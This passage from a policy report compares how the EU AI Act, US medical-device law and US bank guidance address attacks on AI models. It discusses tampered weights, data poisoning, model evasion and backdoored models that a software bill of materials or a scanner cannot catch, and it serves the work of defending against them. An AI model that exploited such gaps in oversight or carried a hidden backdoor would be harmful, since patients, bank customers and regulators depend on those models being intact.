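- **Fraud detection.** The Act lists models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an explicit exception for those that detect financial fraud. A bank could therefore have one model inside Article 15 and another outside it, running on the same server.
- **Insulin dosing.** The Act as adopted in 2024 includes medical devices among the regulated products, so a pump with a learned dosing model would normally be high-risk. A pump that uses only a fixed formula probably wouldn't count as AI at all.
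- **Ride-hailing.** Software that allocates work according to workers' behaviour or personal traits is high-risk. A dispatch system that ranks drivers by how often they accept rides could qualify, while one that simply sends the nearest car probably would not. Systems that dispatch ambulances and other emergency services are on the list by name.

Driverless cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules. A bank's exempt fraud detector is still covered by the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025 and requires them to record, test and approve changes to their computer systems. An unapproved edit to a weight would break that rule whoever made it, so the rule fits the Two Sigma problem better than Article 15 does.

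The developer of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation, including a description of its security measures, for ten years. The system must also log events automatically, and companies must keep these logs for at least six months. A company that kept them for only six months would lose the earliest logs of a tampering episode as long as Two Sigma's, which lasted 21 months, before it ended. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million.

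### Connected medical devices in the US

The maker of the MiniMed pumps recalled in 2019 could not update them. Congress addressed that problem in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the main US law on medical devices. The section covers "cyber devices", which the American Hospital Association's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance for medical device makers* (2023) describes as devices that can connect to the internet and be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA counts a Bluetooth or other radio link as an ability to connect, so the section would cover most modern insulin pumps.

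A manufacturer that applies to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale. It must also provide patches, supply a software bill of materials (a list of the device's software components), and have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. These requirements apply to applications submitted since March 29, 2023, so they don't cover an older pump unless its maker applies to change it.

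The FDA sets out its cybersecurity expectations for medical devices in guidance that it keeps revising. RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance for medical devices* covers the June 2025 version, which dealt with design, labelling and documentation. The FDA (2026) replaced that version in February, with only minor changes. According to DLA Piper (2026), the update was meant to align the guidance with the agency's new quality management rules.

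Section 524B's general duty to keep a device secure isn't specific to AI, and it covers false commands and altered settings as well as altered weights. The FDA dealt more directly with AI models in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which listed data poisoning and model evasion among the threats manufacturers should address. A bill of materials helps less with these threats. A manufacturer could use one to learn that its dosing software contains a component with a known flaw, but a backdoored model would appear on the list under the same name as a clean one.

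Most immediately, the FDA can refuse to let the device on the market. Failing to keep up the required security processes and patches is also a prohibited act, and a court can impose fines for it. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) connects the cybersecurity requirements with a third risk, the False Claims Act. This law lets the government recover up to three times its losses from companies that obtain public money with false claims. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws, though no court had found it liable.

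### Banks and investment firms

The SEC based Two Sigma's $90 million penalty on duties that apply to investment advisers generally, not on a rule about AI models. These duties include having written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations and supervising employees. Advisers must keep those policies, and records of their annual reviews, for five years. The settlement also covered agreements that could have discouraged departing employees from reporting problems to the SEC, so the penalty was not solely for leaving the parameter database open.

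These general duties can cover any of the five places of attack, but a firm may not know exactly what they require until after something has gone wrong.

US banks have more specific guidance about models, but it is weaker. In April 2026 three bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends testing a model before its first use, monitoring its results afterwards and having independent experts challenge its assumptions. It applies the same principles to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor won't disclose the code or data. Comparing a fraud model's decisions with confirmed frauds could reveal an edit that makes the model miss more fraud.

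The guidance is about models that are wrong by accident. It doesn't discuss attackers or who may change a model's parameters. It excludes generative and agentic AI and is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes keeping an inventory of models as common practice and documentation as helpful, but requires neither. A bank that ignores the guidance will face no supervisory criticism for that alone, though regulators can act if poor management of a model amounts to an unsafe practice or breaks a law.

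*Model Risk Management* (2026), in the version issued by the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew a 2021 statement about models that detect money laundering. It announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agentic AI.

| Where the attacker acts | EU AI Act, Article 15 | US section 524B | US bank guidance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Named, for pre-trained components | General security duty | Monitoring might reveal it |
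| Training data | Named | General security duty | Checks on data quality |
| Instructions and settings | General security duty | General security duty | Not discussed |
| Inputs | Named | General security duty | Checks on data quality |
| Commands and outputs | General security duty | General security duty | Not discussed |

### How detailed should the rules be?

In *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen (2022) compared the draft Article 15, which explicitly mentions cybersecurity, with product laws that leave it to guidance. They thought tighter regulation would probably reduce the risk to patients. They also noted that corrupting a model can do damage at scale, whereas an attack on one device stays local.

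Two Sigma's slow response to warnings about its open database supports the case for a specific rule, which the employees who gave those warnings could have cited. Firms may also spend too little on security when other people bear much of the harm, as a patient does when a pump delivers the wrong dose.

The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators counter that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. A uniform rule could also do harm. For example, a law requiring a password on every insulin controller would stop patients and doctors from choosing to go without one for quicker access in an emergency.

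Detailed rules also need technical standards, which take time to write. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly so that companies would have the necessary standards and guidelines first. Some standards may not be possible yet. No current scanner can prove that a language model is free of backdoors, so if a law required such proof, companies would probably just buy a scanner and file its report.

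That objection is much weaker against simple controls, such as second-person approval, signature checks and separate logs, which are cheap and which an inspector can verify without understanding the model. The US bank guidance of 2011 partly covered such controls. It said that only approved parties should be able to alter a model's code, and that banks should log every change so that auditors could check it. The 2026 version omits that passage.
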